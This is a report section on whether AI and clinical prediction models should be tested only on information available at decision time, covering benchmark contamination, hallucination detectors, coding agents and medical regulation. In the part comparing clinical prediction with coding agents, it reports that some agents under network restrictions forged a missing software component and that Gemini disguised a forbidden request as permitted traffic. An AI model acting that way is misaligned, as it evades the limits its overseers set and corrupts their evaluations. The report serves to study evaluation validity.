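### Answers learned in training

A model may also produce a correct fix because its training data included the test's tasks or solutions. This is called contamination, and removing later history from the test files doesn't prevent it. Some researchers call it data leakage, which is easily confused with label leakage.

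OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models about SWE-bench Verified. Given a short piece of one task's description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix. Gemini 3 Flash recalled details of another task and its fix from the task's ID alone. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the description did not call for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced that setting.

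Outsiders can rarely check a model's training data, but StarCoder's developers published theirs. *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) found that the data contained copies or close equivalents of 10.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with an average of 4.8% for Python coding tests. On another coding test, one StarCoder model's success rate was 4.9 times higher for tasks in its training data than for the rest. Memorization probably explains much of that difference, though widely copied tasks may also be easier.

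A clean set of files removes a fix from the test, while contamination calls for tasks that are newer than the training data or unpublished. Forecasting back-tests are harder to classify, because a model may have learned an election result in training without ever seeing the test question. This affects the score in the same way as seeing the question would, and testing on events later than the training data solves both problems.

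### Predicting whether an answer is wrong

A company that runs a chatbot may want a tool that flags answers likely to contain false statements (hallucinations). Such a tool is a prognostic model. The outcome is whether the answer is wrong, and decision time is usually just before the user sees the answer.

To test an error-detection tool, researchers need to know which answers were wrong. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a common test for these tools, labels answers by comparing them with reference answers. In *HaluEval-Wild* (2024), GPT-4 writes a reference answer with the help of five search results and then uses it to judge the chatbot. Using reference answers this way is legitimate because the label is the outcome, which can become known after the prediction. The labels can still be mistaken, for example if a judge treats a correct detail as false because the reference omits it. The instructions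 to judges in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) warn against this.

The leak occurs when the detection tool also receives the reference answer. The tool can then compare the chatbot's answer with the correct one, so its accuracy doesn't show how well it could find errors in real use, when a company relies on the chatbot because it doesn't already have the correct answer.

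It is often fair to use a source document to check for errors. If a chatbot summarizes a contract, the company has the contract and can check the summary against it. But as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points out, no suitable reference exists for most open-ended advice, reasoning or forecasts.

Other tools use the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) or check whether it answers a repeated question consistently. The table shows results collected in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026).

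| What the tool needs | Reported AUROC | Who has it in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activations | 0.96 | The developer, or anyone running an open model |
| Source text | 0.87 | Companies whose chatbots work from documents |
| 5 to 20 answers to each question | 0.79 | Anyone willing to pay for them |

The scores come from different methods and data, so the gap of 0.17 between the first and last rows doesn't measure the value of seeing inside the model. But a company that buys access to a commercial model and has no source text can't use the tool that scored 0.96. It could hope for something closer to 0.79, but with 10,000 questions a day, it would need 50,000 to 200,000 answers a day.

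Access to the activations may not be enough either. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that such detectors did poorly when trained on one dataset and tested on another, even when the questions were similar. They had probably learned clues specific to the first dataset. So a developer with full access can't assume that a published test score will hold for its own users.

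The way researchers obtain wrong answers could be another such clue. For one widely used dataset, ChatGPT wrote 35,000 false answers on request. A tool might learn to recognize how ChatGPT writes when asked to make things up, which would be little help in detecting mistakes a chatbot makes without being asked to.

*LAAF* (2026), a framework for companies that use language models, sorts detection methods by whether the company has source material and whether it can see the model's internal state. This amounts to choosing features that will be available when the tool is used. The right features depend on who will use it, as with insurance claims, which reach Medicare before they reach a clinic.

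### How far the clinical comparison goes

The comparison with clinical prediction works best when a test has a clear decision time and the model can use only stored records, and less well when the system can act. The rule of keeping only what existed by the decision time applies to old news and old code much as it does to a patient's chart.

A coding agent, unlike a hospital's prognostic model, can search for a fact it lacks, and in real work its user usually wants it to. If a programmer has already fixed the bug in a newer version of the software, finding that fix is a good solution. The public tasks are misleading because they all have published fixes, while many bugs in a company's own code have none.

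Blocking the internet removes the published fix, but it also removes manuals and other pages that a programmer would consult. The score may therefore underestimate how well an agent would handle a new bug with internet access. The restriction can also change the agent's behaviour. When Dan and colleagues closed the network, some agents that couldn't download a software component forged one. In one run, Gemini disguised a forbidden request as permitted traffic. Researchers have to check for such behaviour before interpreting the score, which is unnecessary for a clinical formula with a missing laboratory value.

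The system in use may also have better tools than the one tested. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023) examined whether questioning a model could reveal which of its references it had invented. The paper acknowledges that looking up the references in a publication index would catch more of the invented ones. This option was deliberately left out of the test in order to learn about the model, but a company has no reason to do without it.

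The software around the model also affects how many tasks it solves. Dan and colleagues ran the model Inkling with three different programs that let it read and edit files, and it solved between 84.1% and 91.6% of the tasks. A company can give an agent a new tool in an afternoon, whereas a prognostic model's list of inputs normally stays fixed until someone retrains it, even if the hospital changes the data supply.

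Some tests deliberately supply extra information or resources to find the most a system could do. Gupta and colleagues removed the time and memory limits from a test of command-line tasks, which raised scores by about 5 to 10 points, and they present the result as an upper bound. They also told some models to search the project history in SWE-Bench Pro. Qwen3.6 27B then solved 66.8% of the tasks, compared with 51.4% without that instruction and 49.7% without the later history. The 66.8% shows how much the leak could inflate a score, but it would be a poor estimate of the model's skill at repairing software.

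OpenAI's search for contamination also depended on extra information. GPT-5 had access to the real fixes while it questioned the other models, because the aim was to find what they had memorized. For the strongest cases, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

A hospital model's score on the full record is also an upper bound, but diagnosis codes recorded after a decision are never available to the doctor making it. By contrast, the limits on an AI system often come from money, permission or software, and its owner may remove them after the test.

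## Should tests be limited to what deployment provides?

Since 2019, reviewers of medical prediction models have had a standard question about whether a model's inputs will be available when someone uses it. Developers can ignore this question, and many do. In the much-cited papers that Ramadan and colleagues checked, 37 of 92 models used diagnosis codes from the same hospital stay they made predictions about.

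### What existing standards and laws cover

The question comes from PROBAST, the checklist used in the reviews of urinary infection and kidney disease models. *Supplementary material 3 PROBAST (prediction model risk of bias assessment tool) statement* gives its 2019 wording: "Are all predictors available at the time the model is intended to be used?" (Predictors are inputs.) Reviewers can answer yes, probably yes, probably no, no, or no information. Wolff, Moons and colleagues, who introduced the checklist in *PROBAST*, explain that a "no" does not automatically mean a high risk of bias, because reviewers must also use their judgement. They wrote the questions mainly for systematic reviewers, who usually see a study only after its publication, when they can point out an input that arrives too late but can't prevent its use in the study.

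*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) replaced that version in March 2025. Reviewers now consider twice whether the inputs were "available at the time the model was intended to be used", first for how developers built the model and then for how they tested it. The two answers can differ. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the model that learned from a late palliative care code had an AUROC of 0.70 when the code was blank. That score is a fair description of its performance in use, but the model is still badly built, since it predicts 35 deaths when 100 patients will die.

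PROBAST+AI also has a question about "data leakage", which Moons and colleagues define as information from a model's development getting into its evaluation. A study that kept its training and test patients completely separate could pass that question and still use discharge codes. Reviewers would find this problem only through the question about availability.

Moons and colleagues describe the use of prediction models as "largely unregulated and non-standardised". They suggest that journals and funders recommend or require the checklist's criteria, and that regulators use the checklist to assess medical software, though it has no legal force.

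Whereas PROBAST is for people who judge studies, *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists what authors should report in a paper on a prediction model. Under the *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* (2024), authors should name the decision that the model supports and the point in the patient's care at which someone will use it. They should also report how and when they measured each input. According to the checklist, they should measure it no later than when someone would use the model.

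Unlike "available", the word "measured" can include values the doctor does not yet have. For the woman with pneumonia, an author could say in good faith that the hospital measured her urea before the decision, because a nurse had already drawn the blood, even though the doctor did not have the result. Another item, which appears in a completed *TRIPOD+AI Checklist*, covers "poor quality or unavailable" input, but it applies only to papers that develop a model, not to those that test an existing one.

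A journal can require authors to follow TRIPOD+AI, but the guideline covers reporting, not test design. Ramadan and colleagues followed it in describing models they had deliberately made unusable. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) introduces a system for scoring how completely papers report what they should. A paper that openly reports using inputs from after discharge could still score well, though readers would at least know about them.

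Medical device regulators use broader language. In 2021, agencies in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published ten principles of Good Machine Learning Practice, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum issued an international version in January 2025. One principle is that tests should show how a device performs "during clinically relevant conditions". A test hardly fits that description if the model is given diagnosis codes entered a week after the prediction, but the principles do not mention when data are stored and are not binding.

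The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires developers of high-risk systems to use data suited to the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use. These systems include AI in medical devices that an outside body has to assess. A regulator could read the requirement to cover the information available at decision time, although this isn't explicit in the act. The original text applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until as late as August 2028.

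The United States tried compulsory disclosure. Hospitals need certified record software to take part in some Medicare programmes, and since January 2025 developers of that software have had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply with it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarizes these facts, which include the tool's intended use, known risks, training data and performance. The summary does not mention when each input becomes available, so a developer might have been able to complete the list for a model tested on discharge codes. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that the duty covers tools that come with certified software. The duty does not apply to a model that exists only in a research paper.

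This duty is about to end. ONC, the office in charge of certification, proposed in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* to "fully remove" these disclosures, which it calls model cards. The final rule of October 2026 eliminates them, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the rule removes only 14 requirements for certified software, while the proposal would have removed 34 of the 60. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027, according to GAO's review for Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

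Guidance on AI in general is less specific still. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends that organizations demonstrate performance "for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)". The framework is voluntary and does not define "similar". For forecasting and coding tests, the practical rules come from researchers and benchmark owners. For example, Paleka and colleagues give advice on dated search results, and Dan and colleagues decided to remove later versions of the code.

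None of these texts explicitly requires developers to test a model on records as they stood at decision time. In the rest of this section, "matched test" means a test of this kind, which uses the deployment-matched feature set.

### The case for requiring a matched test

Hospitals and insurers use test scores to decide which models to buy, and doctors may then use the models to decide whom to treat. In the example of 1,000 patients, suppose one company sells the full model, with a test AUROC of 0.90, and a competitor sells the model without the late code, with an AUROC of 0.70. A hospital that compares the two scores will buy the first model, which flags nobody on the ward. The second company loses the sale because it tested its model using only information available at decision time. Requiring every company to test this way would remove the disadvantage, which advice to developers can't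 do.

The buyer usually can't find the fault alone. Even reviewers who looked for it rated the inputs of 168 of 169 kidney disease studies "unclear", because the papers left out too much. The number of models also makes it harder to scrutinize each one. Moons and colleagues report that researchers published 381 prognostic models for COVID-19 in the first 15 months of the pandemic.

Checking inputs also takes little time compared with what a failed deployment can waste. Most models draw on a few tables, such as laboratory results, drugs and vital signs, so someone who knows the database can often check thousands of inputs in groups. Epic's original sepsis model raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays in the Michigan study, about 88% of them in patients without sepsis. Five minutes of a nurse's time on each of those stays would have added up to about 580 hours.

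However, Epic's model would have passed a rule about storage times alone, because all its inputs existed at prediction time. The failure became visible only when Kamran and colleagues left out predictions made after clinicians had begun to act. A requirement would therefore have to cover the choice of cutoff as well as the inputs. That choice needs clinical judgement, which makes the check more expensive and easier for developers to dispute.

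### The case against a general requirement

Whether an input is available at decision time depends as much on the hospital as on the input. Medicare has most hospital claims within two months, while a clinic that gets them through an insurer may wait three months or more. Laboratories work at different speeds, and availability can change when a hospital replaces its software. A test that matches conditions at one hospital may therefore give a model more information than it would have at a second and less than it would have at a third. Buyers could then trust an official "matched" score more than they should.

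Some databases also lack the necessary times. Ramadan and colleagues point out that MIMIC, the public database from Boston, has no time stamps for diagnosis codes and omits doctors' running lists of patients' problems. Private records can be just as difficult. According to Albu and colleagues, most hospital record systems don't keep a full history of changes, so the time attached to a value may be when someone last edited it. If journals accepted only tests with complete storage times, researchers who depend on free public data would lose more than large hospitals and software companies, which control their own records.

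Many tests also use late information for good reasons. A hospital that counts last month's infections should use every code and culture result it has. Researchers who compare death rates between hospitals need the finished diagnoses to allow for how ill the patients were on arrival. An insurer might score a model with and without the latest claims to see whether faster billing would be worth the money. And researchers can't measure how much late inputs inflate a score without running a test that includes them. A strict ban on late information would have prevented the experiment by Ramadan and colleagues that exposed the problem.

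Finally, a requirement can produce paperwork that nobody uses. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC justified removing the model cards partly by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC argues that developers will have more time for what care providers need. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion covers the entire rule, so it doesn't show what the cards cost. The lack of demonstrated benefit is also weak evidence against them, because the requirement had existed for only about a year when ONC proposed removing it. Still, supporters of a new disclosure rule would need to explain who will read the disclosures and what those readers will do differently.

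The objections about research and quality measurement are strong against a rule for every test, but much weaker against a rule that applies only when someone claims that a score shows how a model will perform in use. A hospital that counts last month's infections, for example, makes no such claim. The narrower rule still faces the problems of differences between hospitals and missing time stamps.

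### Disclosure, paired scores and stakes

Ramadan and colleagues propose a lighter measure, a "variable availability statement" in each paper. It would name the source of each type of input, state what the researchers assumed about its timing, and explain how these fit the intended use. For a pneumonia model, the researchers might write that laboratory values came from the hospital's laboratory system, that they used the time the laboratory released each result, and that earlier diagnoses came only from bills finalized before the current visit.

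Such a statement takes a few lines and forbids nothing. It would have let the kidney reviewers answer a question they had to leave open for nearly every study. It also makes researchers find out what their time stamps mean before they publish. Ramadan and colleagues want researchers to fix the prediction time in advance and then ask clinicians and database staff about each candidate input. Even an old diagnosis needs care, because a hospital may revise the codes from an earlier stay while it settles the bill with the insurer.

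Disclosure shows that a model used a late input, but not how much that input changed the result. A reader who learns that a model used diagnosis codes from the same stay still can't tell whether the AUROC would fall by 0.01 or 0.15 without them. Reporting a matched test beside the ordinary one would show the size of the drop. In the example of the 1,000 patients, the developer would have to report 0.70 next to 0.90. Researchers could keep their full-record tests, and over time the published pairs would show how large the inflation usually is.

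Two scores are harder to communicate than one, and a company might advertise the higher. Journals could reduce this risk by putting the matched score in the abstract and labelling the other as an upper limit. If storage times are missing, authors may be unable to calculate a matched score. They could still report this, so that readers know the test doesn't show how the model will perform on a ward.

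Strictness could also depend on the stakes, so that most of the effort goes where an error would do the most harm. An exploratory paper might need only an availability statement, while a model for planning beds might need a matched test. A model that helps decide who receives an operation might need a matched test followed by a silent trial at each hospital.

It is easier to tie the requirement to what researchers recommend than to a paper's stakes, which can change after publication or may already be higher than readers assume. Ye and colleagues published their model of high blood pressure as research, but it was already in use in Maine. Kleinberg and colleagues set out to illustrate an economic argument, yet their results could encourage an insurer to postpone people's operations. Researchers who propose that someone act on their predictions should provide a matched test, even if nobody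 has yet bought the model.

### Three points of disagreement

People who favour a requirement and people who oppose one could agree on most of the principles above and still disagree about three facts.

The evidence on how much late information inflates scores is thin, and the results vary. Removing mechanical ventilation lowered a COVID-19 model's AUROC by 0.12, while switching to live data lowered that of Michigan's infection model by only 0.016, a difference that could be due to chance. Removing later versions of the code mattered a great deal for some coding models and not at all for others. Opponents can fairly say that many models' scores would drop only a little. Supporters can reply that no one knows which models those are without running the test, because the size of the drop can't be inferred from the original score.

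Rebuilding the 37 models that used same-stay codes, this time without the codes, would help more than another striking example. MIMIC is open to researchers who complete its access requirements, and some of the original teams may have published their program code. If the typical drop in performance were 0.01, a sentence of disclosure might be enough. If it were 0.10, many published comparisons between models would be unreliable, and the argument for a compulsory matched test would be much stronger.

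Whether researchers can reconstruct when an input became available varies between inputs in the same database. MIMIC, for example, has storage times for heart rates but not for diagnosis codes. For a laboratory test, a hospital may record when the doctor ordered it, when the nurse was due to take the sample, when the nurse took it, and when the preliminary and final results appeared. Albu and colleagues say that researchers can usually extract these times, so a lack of timing data is rarely a good excuse for ignoring when laboratory results became available.

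Albu and colleagues suggest two approaches for inputs without a recorded time. The cautious one is to assume that the information arrived at the end of the period it belongs to. A drug order with a date but no time would count from midnight at the end of that day, and a diagnosis code from the end of the stay. The less cautious one is to use a typical time. If doctors place most drug orders before noon, the researcher can assign 12:00 to every order without a time.

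Suppose a model makes its prediction at 15:30, and the records give the date of each drug order but not the time. A tester can compare a cautious version that leaves out all of that day's orders with one that includes them. If the AUROC is 0.80 without the orders and 0.81 with them, the missing times hardly matter. If it is 0.70 without them and 0.81 with them, the hospital can't tell from old records how well the model would perform in use, and it needs a silent trial.

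Limiting a test to the inputs available in deployment can lower the reported score without making the model worse in use. Removing an input that will be blank on the ward anyway doesn't reduce accuracy there, and retraining without it can improve both the ranking and the predicted risks, as it did in the examples with the palliative care code.

Restriction does harm when it removes information that the doctor would have had. A rule based strictly on storage time excludes a diabetes code from the current stay, though the patient may have had diabetes for 20 years and the staff may know it. Ramadan and colleagues accept that doctors also know some new diagnoses soon after admission, such as burns and broken limbs. Developers can often recover this information from another source. For Medicare admissions, codes from the previous year's bills did slightly better on average than present-on-admission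 codes, and at Atrius Health, claims that were three months old did as well as the clinics' current records. Both results suggest that the loss is modest for outcomes that depend on long-standing illness, but they are less reassuring for decisions that depend on what happened this week.

Albu and colleagues acknowledge that some minor timing leaks may do little harm to a model. They still recommend handling time stamps correctly from the start, because a team that skips this step won't know whether its leaks are minor.

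### An input table for a pneumonia model

One possible rule would require a table of inputs and a test on frozen records. Suppose a hospital wants a model that estimates pneumonia patients' risk of death within 30 days, so that a doctor can decide whom to admit. The model uses age, breathing rate, urea and history of heart failure. The delays in the table are illustrative.

| Input | Source | Storage time | Expected delay | If absent at decision time |
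|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Registration system | When staff register the patient | A few minutes after arrival | Ask the patient |
| Breathing rate | Nursing chart | When the nurse enters the value | 30 minutes after the measurement | Measure it again |
| Urea | Laboratory system | When the laboratory releases the first result | 90 minutes after the blood sample | Use a version of the model without urea, or wait |
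| Heart failure treated at this hospital | Bills for earlier stays | When the hospital finalizes the bill | Two weeks after discharge | Enter "unknown" |
| Heart failure treated elsewhere | Insurance claims | When the claim enters the hospital's copy of the data | Eight weeks after discharge | Ask the patient, or enter "unknown" |

The developer can fill in the first and last columns, which describe the model, but each hospital has to fill in the other three from its own systems. For urea, it could calculate the time from blood sample to stored result for all of last month's tests. An average alone would hide the slow cases, so the hospital should also record how long the slowest tenth took. This division of work partly answers the objection that availability differs between hospitals, because the list of inputs is the same at each hospital even though the delays differ.

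The last column prevents software from storing missing information as a zero. A patient whose claim has not arrived may or may not have had heart failure. For the model to accept "unknown", its developers have to include patients with unknown histories in the training data. Otherwise the software will turn "unknown" into something else, most likely "no".

The hospital's database contains two other inputs that the table leaves out. Diagnosis codes for the current stay are stored after discharge, which rules them out. Antibiotic orders are stored immediately, and nothing in the table's columns would exclude them. The hospital leaves these orders out because the model is supposed to inform the doctor before treatment begins. Someone who knows how the ward works has to make that decision for each input.

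The test then has five steps:

1. Choose a decision time for each past patient by a rule that does not depend on what happened later, such as the moment the doctor opened the form for admitting patients or sending them home.
2. Copy each patient's record as it stood at that moment. Leave out entries stored later, and where someone has since corrected a value, restore the old one.
3. Fill the gaps as the last column of the table prescribes, and run the finished model without retraining it.
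4. Compare the predictions with the outcomes, which can come from the complete record.
5. Report the score, the share of patients for whom each input was missing, and separate results for those patients.

A frozen record should contain the same mistakes as the live system. Albu and colleagues describe a temperature sensor that slips and records something close to room temperature, perhaps 32°C. A researcher who corrects such values by hand makes the test data cleaner than the data on the ward. Albu and colleagues recommend making only corrections that a program can repeat in live use, based solely on earlier values from the same patient.

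Suppose the hospital tests the model on 1,000 past patients, 60 of whom died. With finished records, the model flags 400 patients, including 54 of the 60 who died. At decision time, however, 300 of the patients had no urea result, and the existing software treats a missing result as normal. When tested under those conditions, the model flags 355 patients, including 49 of those who died. The share of deaths it identifies falls from 90% to 82%.

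The frozen test also shows how the hospital could respond. Suppose that for 110 of the 300 patients, a high urea value would move them above the threshold. If doctors wait for those 110 results, 45 turn out to be high, and the model flags the five deaths it had missed. The other 190 patients don't need to wait, because the result would not change the decision. The hospital can then judge whether the earlier warning for those five patients justifies delaying decisions for 110, a trade-off that a single AUROC from finished records would not show.

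Albu and colleagues recommend a check on the program that prepares the data. The tester runs the program once on a complete hospital stay and again on the same stay in stages, adding the entries in the order they arrived. The inputs for each prediction time should be the same in both runs. If they differ, a later entry has affected an earlier prediction. The check will miss a wrong time stamp, because both runs use it.

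For that reason they also suggest reading a random sample of stays to see whether events occur in a sensible order. Another warning sign is an input that seems too important. If a history of bacteria in the blood is the best predictor of bacteria in the blood during the current stay, the program may have counted the current stay as part of the history.

### The same table for a coding agent

An AI agent that repairs software also works from information with sources and dates, so part of the table carries over.

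| Column | Meaning for a coding agent | Does it still make sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The bug report, the project's files, its version history and web pages | Partly, because the agent finds many inputs during the task |
| Source | The user, the project, the internet or the training data | Yes |
| Storage time | When each file, page or fix appeared, and when the training data ended | Yes, for tests on past bugs |
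| Expected delay | Seconds for a web page, perhaps hours for a colleague's answer | Only when the agent depends on people or slow tools |
| If absent | What the agent does when it can't open a page or download a component | Yes, but someone has to observe the behaviour |

The storage time column is the most useful one for a test on past bugs. The tester can use it to identify which later versions of the code to remove and which pages to block because they contain the fix, and to check whether the training data ended before the fix appeared. The column matters much less in live use, because the agent may use anything that exists on the day it works.

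Expected delay is of little use to a company assessing an agent that can search thousands of files in a minute. A more informative column would record the agent's access, including whether it may use the internet, which tools it has and how much it may spend. The company could then compare the test conditions with its own. A score from a test with internet access is too high if the company plans to keep the agent offline, and an offline score may be too low if it plans to allow searches.

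Developers of a prognostic model can specify what happens when urea is missing, and the model will do the same thing every time. An AI agent that lacks a resource may look for another way to do the task, ask the user, give up or, as some did in the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, forge the missing component. Developers can specify how the agent should respond, but they can only find out whether it does so by testing it without the resource.

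The table is least useful for a chatbot that interviews patients. Its most important inputs are patients' answers to its own questions, and patients may misunderstand a question or leave something out. A tester can't rely on a record saved at decision time, because different questions would have produced a different record. Such a system needs tests with real patients, or with simulated patients whose behaviour researchers have compared with that of real people.
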